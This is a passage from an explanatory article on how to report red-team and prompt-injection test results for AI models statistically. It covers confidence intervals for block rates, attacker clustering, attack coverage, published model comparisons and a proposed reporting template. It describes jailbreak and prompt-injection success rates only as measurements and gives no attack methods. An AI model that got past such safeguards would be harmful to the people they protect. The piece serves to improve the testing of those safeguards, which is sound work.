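In the invented test, a block rate of 99.00% would suggest more precision than the data support. One more breach would change it to 98.97%, and the interval of 97.4% to 99.6% is more than two percentage points wide. One decimal place is enough for the interval, and a headline can simply give 99%. The 2.7% that Nguyen and colleagues' model judge produced also suggests too much precision. Four successes in 150 independent cases would have an interval from 1.0% to 6.7%, and these cases weren't independent, because they were 50 requests repeated on three models. Extra decimals are sometimes useful for checking a calculation, but the counts are better for that.

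A report that attackers found no breaches contains no measure of precision. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This could describe ten hours of testing or ten thousand, and only the larger effort would be strong evidence. Many people read only the summary, so it should also give the number of attackers, their hours or attempts, and the upper bound on the breach rate.

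Kaur points out that developers already have everything they need to calculate such bounds. If a model produced no harmful outputs on 520 independent prompts, the number in the widely used test set AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs would be 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the concern is harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer should publish the 0.57% bound instead of writing that no harmful outputs occurred.

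### Presenting a test rate as a deployment rate

A block rate describes the attacks in the test, and real attacks may be different. Kaur shows that without some assumption connecting the two, the test puts no limit on the block rate in deployment. For example, a system could have a clean test record and still fail constantly in use if it were weak against a kind of request that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all real traffic.

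Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the test sets were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This isn't surprising, since most users aren't attacking the system. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison shows only that the test sets don't represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists to check this, and Kaur considers it more urgent to build one than to enlarge the test sets.

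A tester can calculate the effect of attacks that the test didn't cover. If a share *c* of real attacks resembles those in the test, and *U* is the upper limit on the breach rate for those attacks, then the overall breach rate can be as high as:

*cU* + (1 − *c*)

For the invented test, *U* is 2.56%. If the test covered 95% of real attacks, the overall breach rate could be up to 7.4% in the worst case, where every uncovered attack succeeds. The uncovered attacks would account for 5 percentage points of that. Adding new kinds of attack to a test may therefore be more valuable than adding attempts of the same kind. The value of *c* is usually a guess, so a report should list the attacks the test covered and treat the block rate for other attacks as unknown.

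People also confuse the breach rate per attack with the breach rate per conversation. Both are useful, but they aren't interchangeable. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, there is one breach per million conversations.

### What developers publish

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from developers of leading models and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, apparently the Claude 2 figure of 4 in 328. None of the nine included the information about clustering needed to interpret the result. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

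Recent prompt injection results often state the attempt budget, which is an improvement. Schneier on Security gives figures for Claude Opus 5 and other models at one attempt and within 15 attempts, and describes Opus 5 as the most robust model evaluated. But readers can't tell which differences are reliable without the number of scenarios. The last column below shows how many independent scenarios, with up to 15 attempts each, a test would need for an 80% chance of detecting each difference, based on the sample-size formula from the previous section.

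| Models | Success within 15 attempts | Scenarios needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark | 2.0% and 16.5% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% and 5.5% | 460 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% and 2.6% | 9,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | 20.0% and 20.8% | 40,000 |

Testing both models on the same scenarios would reduce these numbers. Even so, a test of ordinary size could show that Opus 5 resists prompt injection much better than Muse Spark, but probably not that it is better than Mythos 5. Rankings of the most secure models often depend on differences this small. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Such a claim needs a confidence interval for the gap between the top model and the next best.

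#### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each type of harm and each model. They fall into four broad groups:

- The design: the type of harm, the attack procedure, what counts as one trial, and the number of responses per prompt.
- The result: the number of trials and harmful outcomes, the intraclass correlation, the effective number of trials, and upper bounds with and without an adjustment for clustering.
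- The strength of the evidence: the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, its power, the success rates of the attack procedure against unsafe and acceptable systems, the likelihood ratio, and the threshold that the ratio had to meet.
- The scope: the strongest claim that the design supports, how closely the test resembles real use, and how well the results hold for reworded prompts and new types of attack.

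In a separate field, the developer would name the other evidence it relies on for harms that are probably too rare to test.

Developers already hold the counts the template requires, but Kaur's claim that they hold all the required data is less true of the success rates against unsafe and acceptable systems, which require separate experiments. A developer who can't complete the success-rate fields should still publish the rest.

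The template also lacks fields for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the number of excluded attempts, the stopping rule, and the number of configurations tried. Each of these can change a block rate of 99% by more than the sampling error does. Kaur separately recommends that developers publish their sampling plan and decision criteria before the test, which would fill some of these gaps. For tests with human attackers, the report should also give the number of attackers and how the breaches were distributed among them, because the intraclass correlation alone can't show that one person was responsible for 12 of 30 breaches.

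### NIST's draft guidance

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31. It had apparently not published a final version by early December. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

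This advice applies equally well to red-team results, but the draft covers only automated benchmarks. The international practices that NAAIMES published in July cover neither red-team testing nor the interpretation of results, and they refer readers to AI 800-2 for some questions about testing AI agents. On November 24, the same NIST center released another draft, open for comment until February 22, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Uplift measures what a breach might lead to, not how often breaches happen, so testers still have no official standard for reporting a block rate.

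### A model results paragraph

One sentence could summarize the result of the invented test: "The system blocked about 99% of 3,000 attempts by 60 attackers (95% confidence interval, 97.4% to 99.6%)." A full report can also include the information readers need to judge that figure. The paragraph below adds invented details about recruitment, the reviewers and 12 time-outs.

Sixty paid volunteers each made 50 attempts to breach one configuration of the system. The testers fixed both numbers in advance. Thirty of the 3,000 attempts ended in a breach, so the block rate was 99.0%. The 95% confidence interval is 97.4% to 99.6%, which allows for the similarity among each attacker's attempts (intraclass correlation 0.135, design effect 7.6). A beta-binomial model gives a lower limit of 96.5%. Six of the 60 attackers (10%, interval 3.8% to 20.5%) succeeded at least once in 50 attempts, and one of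 them made 12 of the 30 breaches. Two reviewers confirmed all 30 breaches and found no others in a random sample of 300 blocked attempts, so the judge may have missed breaches in up to 1.0% of the attempts it counted as blocked. The testers counted 12 time-outs as blocked. If all 12 had been breaches, the block rate would have been 98.6%. These results apply to attackers with similar skills, tools and goals who make 50 attempts each. The test did not measure the block rate against professional teams or attackers with more time.
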